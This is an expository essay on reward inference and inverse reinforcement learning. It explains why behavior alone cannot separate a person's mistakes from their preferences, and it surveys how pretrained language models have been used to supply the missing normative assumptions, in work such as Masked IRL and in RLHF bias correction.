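# Whether pretrained models supply the normative assumptions that reward inference needs

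## Why behavior alone does not reveal what a person wants

Reward inference is the attempt to work out what a person values from their behavior, such as the routes a driver takes or the answers a reader prefers. It estimates a reward function, a rule that gives each state or action a number for how much the person values it. In machine learning, its main technical form is inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and searches for behavior that earns a lot of reward. Economists have worked on nearly the same problem since the 1980s as dynamic discrete choice, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields have arrived at much the same mathematics. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust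 know of is a Google Maps model, fitted to 110 million trips, whose inferred route preferences improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

A machine that merely copied people would repeat their errors and have nothing to guide it in a new situation. A machine with the right reward function could do better than the people it learned from, but inferring that function requires telling their errors apart from what they want. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A helpful machine would keep cigarettes in stock if this person wants to smoke, but not if the smoking is a lapse. The daily behavior is the same either way, so the grounds for calling the smoking a mistake have to come from outside the behavior.

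One possible source of the missing normative assumptions is a pretrained model, a neural network trained to predict a very large body of human text or video. In this material, people often say what they wanted and where they went wrong. Whether such a model can supply the missing assumptions depends first on what those assumptions are.

### Policies, reward functions and planners

The clearest statement of the gap is by Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, a preprint that appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2018. They place a person in an environment with a set of states and a set of available actions. The person's policy, written π, gives the action the person takes in every state, including states that may never come up. A reward function R gives each pair of state and action a number between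 −1 and 1. Between the two stands a planner p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. Everything that lies between wanting and doing belongs to the planner: foresight and skill, but also forgetfulness, false beliefs and weakness in the face of temptation. The person is then a pair (p, R), and the behavior is what the planner makes of the reward function:

p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann call any pair that satisfies this equation a decomposition of the policy. A mistake is then an act that p produces even though an available alternative would have served R better.

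They then consider the easiest possible case for the observer, in which it knows the environment perfectly and knows the whole of π, so further watching could teach it nothing. The observer still has one equation with two unknowns, like someone who is told that two numbers add up to twelve and asked to name the first.

### One algorithm, three reward functions

In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong uses a toy agent, H, to illustrate the problem. H can press two buttons, B(0) and B(1), and only an outsider can press a third, X. H starts by pressing B(0) over and over. If the outsider presses X, H switches to B(1), and another press of X switches H back. After a large number of turns, H shuts off. This is H's entire algorithm.

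Three reward functions, each paired with a different account of X, fit every button press H makes but have different implications for when H is making a mistake. R(0) grows with the number of times H presses B(0). If it is correct, X is something like coercive brain surgery, which makes H act against its own values. R(1) grows with the number of times H presses B(1). If it is correct, X frees H from tiresome social obligations and lets it do what it wanted all along. R(2) rewards B(0) when the outsider has pressed X an even number of times and B(1) when the count is odd. If it is correct, X changes which button gives H pleasure, and H is perfectly rational throughout.

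Several readers of the essay objected that H is too crude to have values at all. One compared it to a retractable pen, which also has a button but is not thought to have preferences. Armstrong answered that H is an example, not a proof, and that many unexamined human values shift in much the same way, under influences whose relevance is itself unclear. He also drew on a commenter's mention of chess programs. A program that protects its bishops may be playing to keep them, or it may be playing to win with a badly programmed estimate of what a bishop is worth. The objection is a fair criticism of the toy example, but it does not affect the general results, which do not involve buttons.

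### Any reward function fits any behavior

The first result is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. One such planner ignores its input and always returns π. The proof is trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann say, but it implies that even full knowledge of what a person would do in every circumstance rules out no reward function. The smoker's behavior is consistent with valuing health, cigarettes, or the color of the packet.

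Perhaps a cautious machine could get by without knowing which. Here the relevant quantity is regret, the value lost by following one policy instead of the best one. Write V(π, R) for the total reward that policy π can expect under R, and V\*(R) for the most that any policy can expect. Then

Reg(π, R) = V\*(R) − V(π, R)

Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for machines with a corrupted reward signal. Whatever policy such a machine adopts, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

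Let R be the reward function with the largest gap between its best and worst policies, and let G be that gap. If the machine's policy falls x below the best when the true reward function is R, it falls G − x below the best when the true reward function is −R, because negating the rewards reverses the ranking of policies. The two losses add up to G, so hedging between R and −R can reduce the larger loss to G/2 but no lower.

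This is a worst-case bound, so it allows for the possibility that people want the reverse of everything they appear to want. Dismissing that possibility as too unlikely to plan around requires a probability distribution over reward functions, and the behavior does not provide one.

### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Results of this type, known as no-free-lunch theorems, are common in learning theory. The standard way around them is to prefer simple hypotheses, which is how scientists choose among the infinitely many physical laws that fit any finite set of measurements. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that a preference for simplicity does not pick out the right decomposition.

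They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. Then they write down three decompositions that no sensible person would accept:

- **The indifferent planner with zero reward.** The planner returns π for any input, and the reward function is 0 everywhere. The person wants nothing and acts this way regardless.
- **The greedy planner with a reward for whatever the person did.** The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward function gives 1 to the action that π prescribes in each state and 0 to all others. The person wants exactly what the person does, down to the last slip of the tongue.
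- **The negation of both parts.** The planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function gives −1 to whatever π prescribes and 0 to the rest. Every act is the worst one available.

All three reproduce the policy exactly. Under the first two, the person never makes a mistake, and under the third, everything the person does is a mistake. A machine that maximized the first reward function on the smoker's behalf would have no reason to do anything. With the second, it would supply the next cigarette on schedule, and with the third, it would do anything except what the smoker does.

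These degenerate decompositions are also about as short as a decomposition can be. A very short program turns any decomposition of π back into π by applying the planner to the reward function, so even the simplest decomposition cannot be much shorter than π itself. The degenerate ones add little to π. Given a program for π, the indifferent planner needs one more instruction, to ignore the input and run π. The reward function in the second decomposition needs a comparison that outputs 1 if the action matches what π prescribes and 0 otherwise, and the greedy planner is a loop that looks for a maximum. Each degenerate decomposition therefore exceeds the minimum length by at most a small constant, given a reasonable programming language. The constant does not depend on how complicated the person is, so it would be negligible next to the enormous program for a human being's π.

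Flipping signs gives an even simpler alternative explanation of the same behavior. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that reverses the sign of the reward function it receives and then proceeds as p would, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, because the two reversals cancel. This works for every decomposition, including the correct one, and adds only two minus signs. Suppose the smoker wants health but has a weakness for nicotine. A desire for illness, pursued incompetently by the sign-reversed planner, explains the smoker's behavior equally well and takes almost no more words to state. A machine that inferred this desire for illness and pursued it capably would bring about the worst available outcome by the smoker's own standards.

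Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the decomposition people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. Their example is anchoring, the bias by which an irrelevant number shifts a judgment. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable decomposition has to specify the size of this effect for each person and product, and account for why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also has to resolve cases where judgments of rationality differ between cultures, between individuals, and within one individual depending on the order of the questions. π contains none of this information. The claim remains a conjecture because "reasonable" has no formal definition, and Armstrong and Mindermann remark that such a definition would probably solve the whole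 problem. The conjecture matters little to the argument, because if it were false, the correct decomposition would only tie with the degenerate ones in complexity, and it would still tie with its own negation.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length penalizes the greedy planner, which must consult π once for every available action, but not the indifferent planner, which consults it only once. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone favors the zero reward, and limiting that of the planner alone favors the greedy planner. Requiring both parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but one could still divide the states into two groups and use one degenerate decomposition in each. Rohin Shah, introducing a repost of Armstrong's essay, cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly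 carry over to regularization, the techniques machine learning engineers use to discourage needlessly complicated models. Shah treats the argument as suggestive for regularization.

A reader of the repost raised a more practical objection, arguing that someone who uses a kitchen knife to make a sandwich, when they could just as easily have stabbed themselves in the gut, has given evidence against the negated reward function. The reader suggested that a few obvious constraints of this kind might be enough. Armstrong agreed that such constraints rule out a great many reward functions, but denied that a few of them would leave only safe ones, and added that nobody had yet spelled them out in enough detail to make the inference work. The two did not settle how many constraints it would take. But the sandwich counts as evidence only for someone who already believes that people do not want to stab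 themselves, or that they are at least roughly competent at getting what they want, and neither belief comes from observing the behavior.

### Ambiguities that more observation removes

Inverse reinforcement learning also has better-known ambiguities that are distinct from this one. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sort them into two kinds. Representational ambiguity arises because adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, changes no choice in any environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 therefore represent the same preferences as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. (Amin and Singh also include in this category the constant reward function, under which all behavior is optimal.) Experimental ambiguity arises because a person in a single environment may not have to choose between two things they value differently.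 Observing the same person in other environments can resolve this ambiguity. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can design the environments freely needs only a small number of them to recover the reward function up to an added constant and a positive multiplier.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that when a person chooses with some randomness, behavior in one environment leaves one free number per state. For a given policy, the observer can assign any long-run value to each state, and exactly one reward function will then fit. In effect, the observer cannot separate what the person enjoys now from what the person is looking forward to. Rawat and Rust point out a special case in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of its probability, which always fits perfectly. This resembles the greedy decomposition, since it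 values whatever the person tends to do. Here, however, more evidence helps. Cao and colleagues prove that behavior in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different rates of discounting the future, determines the reward function up to a constant.

All these remedies take the planner as given. Amin and Singh assume that the person behaves optimally in each environment, and Cao and colleagues assume a specific form of near-optimal behavior. Without such an assumption, a second environment only adds more policy to explain, which the indifferent planner reproduces as easily as the first. That is why Armstrong and Mindermann treat the ambiguity between planner and reward function as a separate and worse kind. Even knowing the planner is not always enough. People seem to discount the future hyperbolically, so a short delay matters a great deal to them today and hardly at all a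 month from now. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the behavior of such agents generally carries too little information to identify the policy that would be best for them.

### Boltzmann rationality

In practice, researchers fix the planner by assumption, and the usual choice is Boltzmann rationality, also called noisy rationality. The person picks better actions more often, but not always. If Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, counting what follows later, then the probability of the action is

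P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b))

where the sum runs over all available actions b. The number β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 choices are random, and as β grows they approach perfection. With two options whose values differ by 1, a person with β = 1 takes the better one about 73 percent of the time, and a person with β = 3 about 95 percent. The formula builds in a plausible regularity, that people slip more often when the options are close. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes it as the dominant model in the safety training of language models, where the behavior in question is a human judge choosing between two possible answers. Engineers typically treat β as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of the judges, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026).

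This is a substantive assumption about what counts as an error, not just a technical convenience. It implies that in any given state, the action a person takes most often is the best one for that person, and only the rarer ones can be mistakes. Behavior cannot confirm this. In a single choice, negating both β and the reward function gives exactly the same probabilities, so simply making β positive already excludes the mirror-image person of the previous argument.

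Even when β is positive, the formula does not determine whether the person has made a mistake. Rawat and Rust explain that economists derive it from a person who always chooses optimally but responds to things the observer cannot see. An early Bayesian version of inverse reinforcement learning instead treats the variation in the person's choices as failure to optimize. Maximum-entropy methods attribute it to a preference for varied behavior, which they include directly in the objective. For a single choice, all three accounts predict the same frequencies, but the number of mistakes they imply ranges from none to a great many.

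When people's errors are systematic, the Boltzmann assumption gives wrong answers, and more data makes things worse. An observer who relies on it will conclude that someone who lights a cigarette at nearly every opportunity values smoking highly, and each further cigarette will strengthen that conclusion. Evans and colleagues tested a small case in which an agent walks through a town with a donut store and a vegetarian cafe. It ends up at the donut store in two of three episodes. Under a model that allows only for random noise, these choices suggest that the agent prefers donuts. Their own model also allows for hyperbolic discounting, under which someone can sincerely set out for the cafe but give in when the donuts are a few steps away. This model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the cafe, and a higher one if heavy random noise is given a lower prior probability.

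That reading is better, but it still depends on an assumption. Evans and colleagues treat the pull of nearby donuts as a bias in the planner. Someone else could treat it as a real taste for immediate pleasure, include it in the reward function, and fit the same three walks.

*Human irrationality* (2021) describes a simulated person who can look only a few steps ahead and so walks to a nearby reward, unaware of a larger one farther off. An observer who assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the far reward cannot be much better. Across the biases simulated in that work, the harm from wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality was much larger than the differences between biases. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that tuning β to the individual helps but cannot always capture a systematic bias, because changing β makes the modeled person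 more or less erratic but cannot make them err in a particular direction.

The most encouraging result comes from Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They first prove that an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward function, though their construction is contrived, placing the biases at exactly the actions the observer happens to see. They then show that under a smoothness condition, which they consider natural for many real biases, the expected error in the reward function is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, so better psychology would mean better inference. However, measuring the model's error requires knowing how the model would behave under the *true* reward function. Hong and colleagues also assume that the correct model and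 the data together single out one reward function. The theorem therefore gives good reason to refine a roughly correct model of the person, but no way to tell from behavior whether a model is roughly correct.

### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredient a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about the planner, the reward function or both that cannot be derived from observed behavior and that favors some decompositions over others. Boltzmann rationality is one, and so is classifying hyperbolic discounting as a bias. Such assumptions can be easy to overlook. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes research that estimates people's planners from tasks in which the reward is already known. One study measured driving skill by assuming that drivers do not want to hit obstacles, which hardly anyone would dispute but which was not inferred from the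 driving itself.

The paper presents its result as an instance of David Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". Hume argued that no description of how things are yields a conclusion about how they ought to be unless some further premise connects the two. Here behavior is the "is", the reward function plays the part of the "ought", and the connecting premise is an assumption about the planner. In probabilistic terms, the likelihood of a policy given a reward function is a sum over all possible planners, each weighted by its own prior probability:

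P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

Without the weights P(p), the sum is undefined and the inference cannot start.

The comparison with Hume is looser than the word "instance" suggests. What a person wants is arguably a psychological fact, in which case the gap is between two sets of facts, and a different kind of evidence might close it. The obvious proposal is to look inside the head, which Armstrong and Mindermann consider using a poker example. Alice holds a full house, and only one unlikely hand could beat her, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. She calls. She may want the money and be going by the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have taken his confidence as a sign that he holds the winning cards. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other in this situation, yet they lead to the same action. Her decision procedure would distinguish them,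 since she would estimate her chance of winning from the cards in the first case and from Bob's manner in the second. But the observer would have to know which part of the procedure represents that chance, and because nothing in a brain is labeled, identifying it takes further assumptions.

The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, yet people routinely attribute wants and errors to one another, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity. For a machine, such assumptions can take the form of a reward prior, meaning the probabilities it assigns to reward functions, or to whole decompositions, before it observes any behavior.

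## How a pretrained model enters the inference

Stuart Russell doubted that the impossibility result mattered much in practice. His example was a chess game that Garry Kasparov, then world champion, won against IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The moves are consistent with Kasparov trying to lose and failing, but Russell argued that it would be ridiculous to believe this.

Armstrong replied, in *Large language models can provide normative assumptions*, that he himself had sometimes tried to lose at chess to his young daughter, to give her confidence, without making it too obvious. He occasionally won anyway because she missed the trick he had left open for her. Russell's reading of the Deep Blue game is right because Kasparov was playing in public for $700,000. If Kasparov were playing his own small daughter for 700,000 Monopoly dollars, he would probably not be playing his best chess. A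 machine cannot take the meaning of that context as given, since both kinds of dollar are pieces of colored paper.

Armstrong proposes that language models have already learned this meaning. When people write about others, they constantly explain what those people wanted and where they went wrong. A model that has learned to predict such writing has absorbed its normative assumptions, and a user can elicit them by asking. The theorem still holds because the assumptions come from the text, not the behavior.

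Armstrong tried this on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. In the first prompt, Kasparov plays Deep Blue for the prize money and moves his queen to d3 when d4 would have been better. Asked whether Kasparov really wants to win, GPT-3 answered that he definitely does, given his passion for chess, the money and the prestige. In the second prompt, Kasparov makes the same move against his young daughter, whom he is trying to encourage to play. This time GPT-3 answered that his intentions are hard to know for certain, but that he probably cared more about her enjoyment than about winning. Armstrong also described someone who goes red in the face and shouts insults at people. GPT-3 gave the obvious answer, that this person does not wish to help them. Asked whether any context would change that, it described one in which the others had done something wrong and the person was shouting to try to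 make them see it.

The two prompts are dated and informal evidence about language models. Both include the fact that the move is poor, and the second also includes Kasparov's wish to encourage his daughter, which gives away most of the answer. But the pair does isolate the step that behavior cannot supply, because the queen goes to the same square both times and only the surrounding description changes the move from a blunder into something closer to kindness. Armstrong concluded that language models do overcome the problem, provided their words refer to the right things and their concepts extend sensibly to new situations.

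### Cake every night

Bayes' rule shows where such a judgment would enter the calculation. For a planner p, a reward function R and an observed policy π, it reads

P(p, R | π) ∝ P(π | p, R) P(p, R)

The last factor is the reward prior, and the factor before it is the likelihood, which measures how well the decomposition predicts the behavior. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the likelihood is 1 if p(R) = π and 0 otherwise. Observing the behavior therefore rules out the decompositions that do not fit it and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged.

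Take a person who eats cake every night. (The numbers here are invented.) One reading is that the person values cake and plans well. Another is that the person values health and acts on impulse whenever there is cake in the house, which is always. Suppose that a language model, given some description of this person, puts the first reading at 0.2 and the second at 0.8. Both readings predict cake tonight with certainty. After one night, the probability of the first is

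(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.2

Each further night also multiplies both terms by 1. The posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, and that ratio is 1 however long the observation lasts. If a different language model had supplied priors of 0.6 and 0.4, those would not have changed either, so more nights of observation would not bring the two models' probabilities closer together.

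When errors are random, by contrast, a few observations can outweigh the language model's prior. Suppose that under the first reading the person values cake but forgets it one night in ten, and under the second the person values health but slips one night in ten. Each night of cake is then nine times as probable under the first reading. The odds move from 1:4 to 9:4 after one night of cake and to 729:4 after three, so the probability of the first reading rises from 0.2 to above 0.99.

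This works only because both readings limit mistakes to one night in ten. Someone who values health but makes a mistake on nine nights in ten would eat cake as often as the cake lover does, so observing more nights would never distinguish them. As with the sign-reversed planner, an observer can identify mistakes from the data only by already assuming that people do the better thing more often than the worse one.

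One could object that real people give more evidence of what they want than a nightly slice of cake. Evans and colleagues describe a town with a vegetarian cafe and two donut stores. Alice takes the shortest path towards the cafe but stops at a donut store on the way. Someone who wanted donuts and planned well would not have taken this route, because the other donut store was closer to where she started. Beth takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the tempting store. Evans and colleagues showed people these walks after earlier episodes in which the agent had gone to the cafe. The explanations people rated highest were that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. A cake eater who asks a housemate to hide the tin is behaving like Beth, which counts against the reading that the person simply wants cake and plans well.

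The theorem counts against that reading as stated. A person who values both cake and being seen to resist it would also hide the tin, and the theorem guarantees that some fully rational reading fits whatever else the person does. Evans and colleagues could draw conclusions from Alice's detour because they had fixed in advance what an agent might consist of: its utilities, its beliefs, whether, how and how strongly it discounts the future, and how much random noise affects its choices. They spread prior probability evenly over the possibilities on that list. Choosing the list was the normative assumption, because it gave everything else a prior probability of zero.

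### Where the model can act

A pretrained model can supply probabilities for reward functions or for planners. It can also infer a goal directly from a description of behavior, without using the formula. It can select the features that the reward function may depend on, or provide the starting weights of the network that represents the reward function. Working systems exist for all of these uses, and they differ in whether later behavior can correct what the model contributed.

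The clearest example of a prior over rewards comes from Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*. They consider a recommender that has no record of a new user's choices. They give a language model a short profile, such as a woman between 39 and 54 who commutes by train in Switzerland, and ask how many francs she would pay to save an hour of travel. An answer of 30 francs means that a minute of travel weighs as much as half a franc. They ask similar questions about the other attributes and use the converted answers as the center of a bell-shaped prior over the user's preferences. The recommender then updates this prior by Bayes' rule as it observes the user's choices.

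Before the first choice, this prior predicted people's decisions better than an uninformed one on all seven datasets, by 5 to 40 percentage points. The advantage faded quickly, and on three of the datasets a single observed choice closed the gap in accuracy. By a stricter score that also penalizes misplaced confidence, the prior was about as useful as a survey of 6 to 40 people. Most of this benefit came from general knowledge of the task, since leaving out the personal profile made little difference on most datasets. The ranges the language model gave for its own estimates were also far too narrow. They had to be about sixteen times wider before the system could learn properly from them, so Arcanjo and colleagues set the width by hand.

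A bad prior of this kind does limited damage because the user's choices soon outweigh it, but this happens only because the planner is fixed. The system assumes the Boltzmann rationality formula, so it counts whatever a person keeps choosing as what the person wants. The test also rewards predicting choices, so a system that correctly predicts the nightly cake gets a perfect score whether or not the cake is a mistake. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has pointed out that greater predictive accuracy only improves the imitation of the person. A machine could do better only through its model of the person's mistakes, which Christiano calls "the main affair."

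A language model can also shape the prior over rewards without outputting a probability. In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes candidate reward functions as code from recordings of expert behavior, and an evolutionary search improves them. Any reward function that the language model would never generate is effectively excluded. The advantage is that a person can read and check the resulting code.

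For planners, the most direct case is *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, which replaces the single rationality parameter β with a separate value for each human judgment. A language model looks at two answers and at the one the person chose, and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. Then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which the system starts to discount a judgment heavily and k is how abruptly it does so. In the larger of two experiments, three out of four training labels favored an answer typical of some known bias. With β fixed at 1, the resulting model gave the unbiased answer less than 2 percent of the time. With β set case by case, it did so 67.6 percent of the time, against 42.4 percent for the model before this training.

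Because β stays between 0 and 1, the method can ignore a suspect judgment but can't treat it as evidence for the opposite preference. It improves results by letting the minority of unbiased labels dominate. The gains exceeded 80 points for types of bias that the language model recognized well, but were at most one point where it was close to guessing. The experimenters also used 20 labeled examples of each bias to find the types for which the model's verdicts were backward, and reversed those verdicts. The dataset marks one option in each question as the least biased, and there is no such answer key for the cake example.

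The language model can also serve as the planner, as a commenter on Armstrong's post suggested. The commenter argued that texts inferring people's goals from their behavior are rare and often wrong, because goals are hard to put into words, while descriptions of behavior are much easier to write. The commenter therefore proposed having the model predict behavior from a given goal, then using Bayes' rule to infer the goal from observed behavior. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with a robot. A person and the robot assemble nine blocks into one structure, and each sees only a private picture of how it should look from their own side. For every picture the person might have, a language model generates plausible next moves, and a second step compares them with what the person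 has done. A Boltzmann planner would have required solving a separate planning problem for each picture.

In a pilot with five graduate students, the robot needed fewer steps than a version without this inference, and participants trusted it more. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a similar method for conversation, called GOOD, in which a language model simulates the user under each candidate goal. In both systems, the language model's predictions about people's errors serve as the system's theory of human error. Since no one has to write that theory down, it isn't available for anyone to inspect.

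Armstrong's own proposal is the direct interpreter, which takes a description of behavior and returns a goal. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) tests a simple version with toy blocks. When an agent stacks block A on S and then C on A, the model correctly identifies the goal as a tower with C on A and A on S. When given only one uninformative move, it sometimes sensibly assigns equal probability to the candidate goals. But this type of interpreter returns a single answer that combines the prior and the likelihood. If its answer about the cake eater changes, an engineer cannot tell whether the change came from the model's assumptions about what people want or about how they go wrong.

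The choice of model also appears to matter. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) elicited probabilities over sets of options from nine openly available models and concluded that the result depends as much on the model as on the question. A few observed journeys would correct for this dependence in an estimate of a traveler's value of time, but nothing in the person's behavior would correct for it in the odds on the cake.

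A pretrained model's influence is least visible when it supplies the starting weights. The reward model in the cognitive bias experiment, for example, began as a copy of the language model Mistral-7B, so it had already been trained on text before it was trained on any human judgments. The influence is easier to see when the pretrained model chooses the features. In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024), a robot observes people throwing away a can in different ways, and a language model proposes a preference that would explain the difference. The robot then considers only the features relevant to that preference. In terms of Bayes' rule, this removes from the prior every reward function that depends on any other feature.

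### Masked IRL

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025; presented at the robotics conference ICRA in 2026) describes a more recent system that works by choosing features. In its example, a robot arm carries a mug of coffee across a table, past a laptop and a person. Someone guides the arm along a curved path to demonstrate the task. The curve might mean that the robot should avoid the laptop, stay near the person, or just move in curves. With few demonstrations, a learning system easily picks the wrong interpretation.

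The person also gives an instruction, such as to stay away from the laptop. The robot represents the scene as 19 numbers, which give the position and rotation of its gripper and the positions of the person, the laptop and the table. A language model, GPT-4o, receives the instruction and a description of these numbers, and creates the mask by marking each number as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0).

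If the instruction is vague, another language model, GPT-5, clarifies it first. GPT-5 receives the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, and must identify which object would explain the difference between the two paths. If the person says only "Stay away" and the arm swings wide around the laptop, the clarified instruction is to stay away from the laptop.

The reward function itself is a smaller neural network, trained to minimize

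J(θ) = L_IRL(θ) + λ L_mask(θ)

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable weights. The first term is small when the demonstrated paths are probable under the inferred reward function. The second term comes from a simple test. The system adds random noise to one of the 19 numbers and measures how much the reward changes:

L_mask(θ) = E Σ (1 − m_j) |r(s with number j perturbed) − r(s)|

The sum runs over the states s along a path and over the 19 numbers, and E is the average over the training examples. If the mask marks number j as relevant, m_j is 1 and the term is zero. If it marks the number as irrelevant, the term penalizes any change in the reward, so the network learns to ignore that number. The constant λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to fitting the demonstrations.

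GPT-4o sometimes marks a relevant number as irrelevant. With a penalty, the network can still learn from the demonstrations to use that number, whereas deleting it would be simpler but would make this impossible. In the experiments, deletion did well with perfect masks but poorly with GPT-4o's.

Most of the tests used simulated people who cared about up to five things: the distances to the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the angle of the mug. A simulated person could seek, avoid or ignore each of these, which gives 242 possible preferences. The researchers trained the system on 40 of them and fine-tuned it on 30 new ones. They scored it on how often it picked whichever of two paths had the higher reward under the simulated person's true reward function. The system beat an earlier method, which feeds the instruction into the reward network, by up to 15 percent. The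 earlier method needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do comparably well.

With deliberately vague instructions, GPT-5's suggestions included the right one 76.4 percent of the time. The masks' score on a combined measure of missed and wrongly included features rose from 0.67 to 0.78, compared with 0.88 for clear instructions. On a real robot, with 1,200 demonstrations by two experts, the learned reward functions led to paths with 44.8 percent less regret than the earlier method's. With perfect masks, the reduction was 59.4 percent, so errors in GPT-4o's masks still increased regret.

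These are solid results on the ambiguity they address, which is the question of what the person cares about when a few demonstrations fit several answers. But the system takes its planner from the standard literature. It assumes that a person chooses a path τ with probability

P(τ | instruction) ∝ exp(R(τ | instruction))

where R(τ | instruction) is the total reward along the path. This is Boltzmann rationality with β set to 1, applied to whole paths. The masks narrow down the reward functions and leave that assumption exactly as it was.

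Suppose someone wants the mug kept away from the laptop but misjudges the distance and regularly steers too close. The person says only "laptop." Even if GPT-4o correctly marks the positions of the gripper and the laptop as relevant, the reward function will favor paths close to the laptop, because the demonstrations make those paths probable. The clarification step would not catch this either, because the researchers instructed GPT-5 that if the person names an object and the arm moves near it, the clarified command is to stay close to that object. GPT-5 may well have learned from its training text that people misjudge distances, but the researchers instructed it to treat the movement as what the person wants.

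*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) deals with cases where people give too little weight to a feature because they have too much to keep track of or because the movement is physically awkward. The robot can respond by asking about that feature specifically. This should help when the person has neglected something, but someone who misjudges the distance to the laptop every time is likely to misjudge it again in any further demonstration.

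## Telling mistakes from preferences with a language model

Someone who steers a mug close to a laptop may have misjudged the distance or may want the mug there. An interpreter has to judge from the act and its context whether it shows a mistake or a preference. Human writing offers a language model several cues for this.

Anchoring is a useful case because almost everyone agrees that it is a bias. Suppose, with invented figures, that a researcher has a buyer write down the number 60 and then bid for a keyboard. The buyer bids $50, but would have bid $20 after writing down 12. Both bids fit a decomposition in which the buyer wants the keyboard cheaply and the number distorts the bid. They also fit one in which the buyer plans well and enjoys paying more after seeing a higher number. Yet Armstrong, in *Normative assumptions*, an essay on how people recognize irrationality, reports never having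 heard anyone argue that people really value goods this second way.

### Five cues and an anchored bid

After learning that the number was random, the buyer might say, "I shouldn't have let that affect me." Armstrong turns this kind of regret into an explicit normative assumption that when people express it, what they imply about their reward function is true. He distinguishes regret about an outcome from regret about one's own act. A buyer who finds the keyboard cheaper next door may just have been unlucky, while one who asks, "Why didn't I stop to think?" is calling the bid itself an error.

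Using the remark as evidence requires this assumption because speaking is also behavior, so the impossibility result applies to it too. Armstrong's example is someone who receives either a sword or an iPhone, and who claims to be happy with the sword but unhappy with the phone. If such remarks are accurate, this person prefers the sword. But the person could still be perfectly anti-rational, preferring the sword, wanting to lie about it, and failing to. Seeing the person try to get the sword makes this less plausible, given some preference for simple explanations. The assumption also needs exceptions, since thanking a beloved relative for a present is weak evidence of liking it. With the anchored buyer, the more likely problem is that they say nothing, because someone who never notices the number's influence has nothing to regret.

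One could also ask the buyer, who would probably mention a good keyboard and a low price but not numbers. But people lie, flatter themselves and leave things out. Armstrong considers training a system on a database of statements labeled as lies or half-truths. Those labels are human statements too, so the labelers' biases would determine which of the speakers' statements count. This buyer, unlike one who is haggling, has no reason to mislead, so a stated goal is fairly good evidence here.

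Emotions can reveal unstated goals. *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (2024) gives the example of Amy, who was rejected by a state college. A friend who knows about the rejection and sees her disappointment can infer that she wanted to go there. If Amy blames her own application, she may also feel regret. Emotions reveal goals because they reflect how people evaluate a situation against their goals, not just the situation itself, as *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025) explains. A buyer who enjoyed paying more after seeing a high number would be pleased to get the keyboard for $50, so a buyer who winces at the price probably doesn't have that preference.

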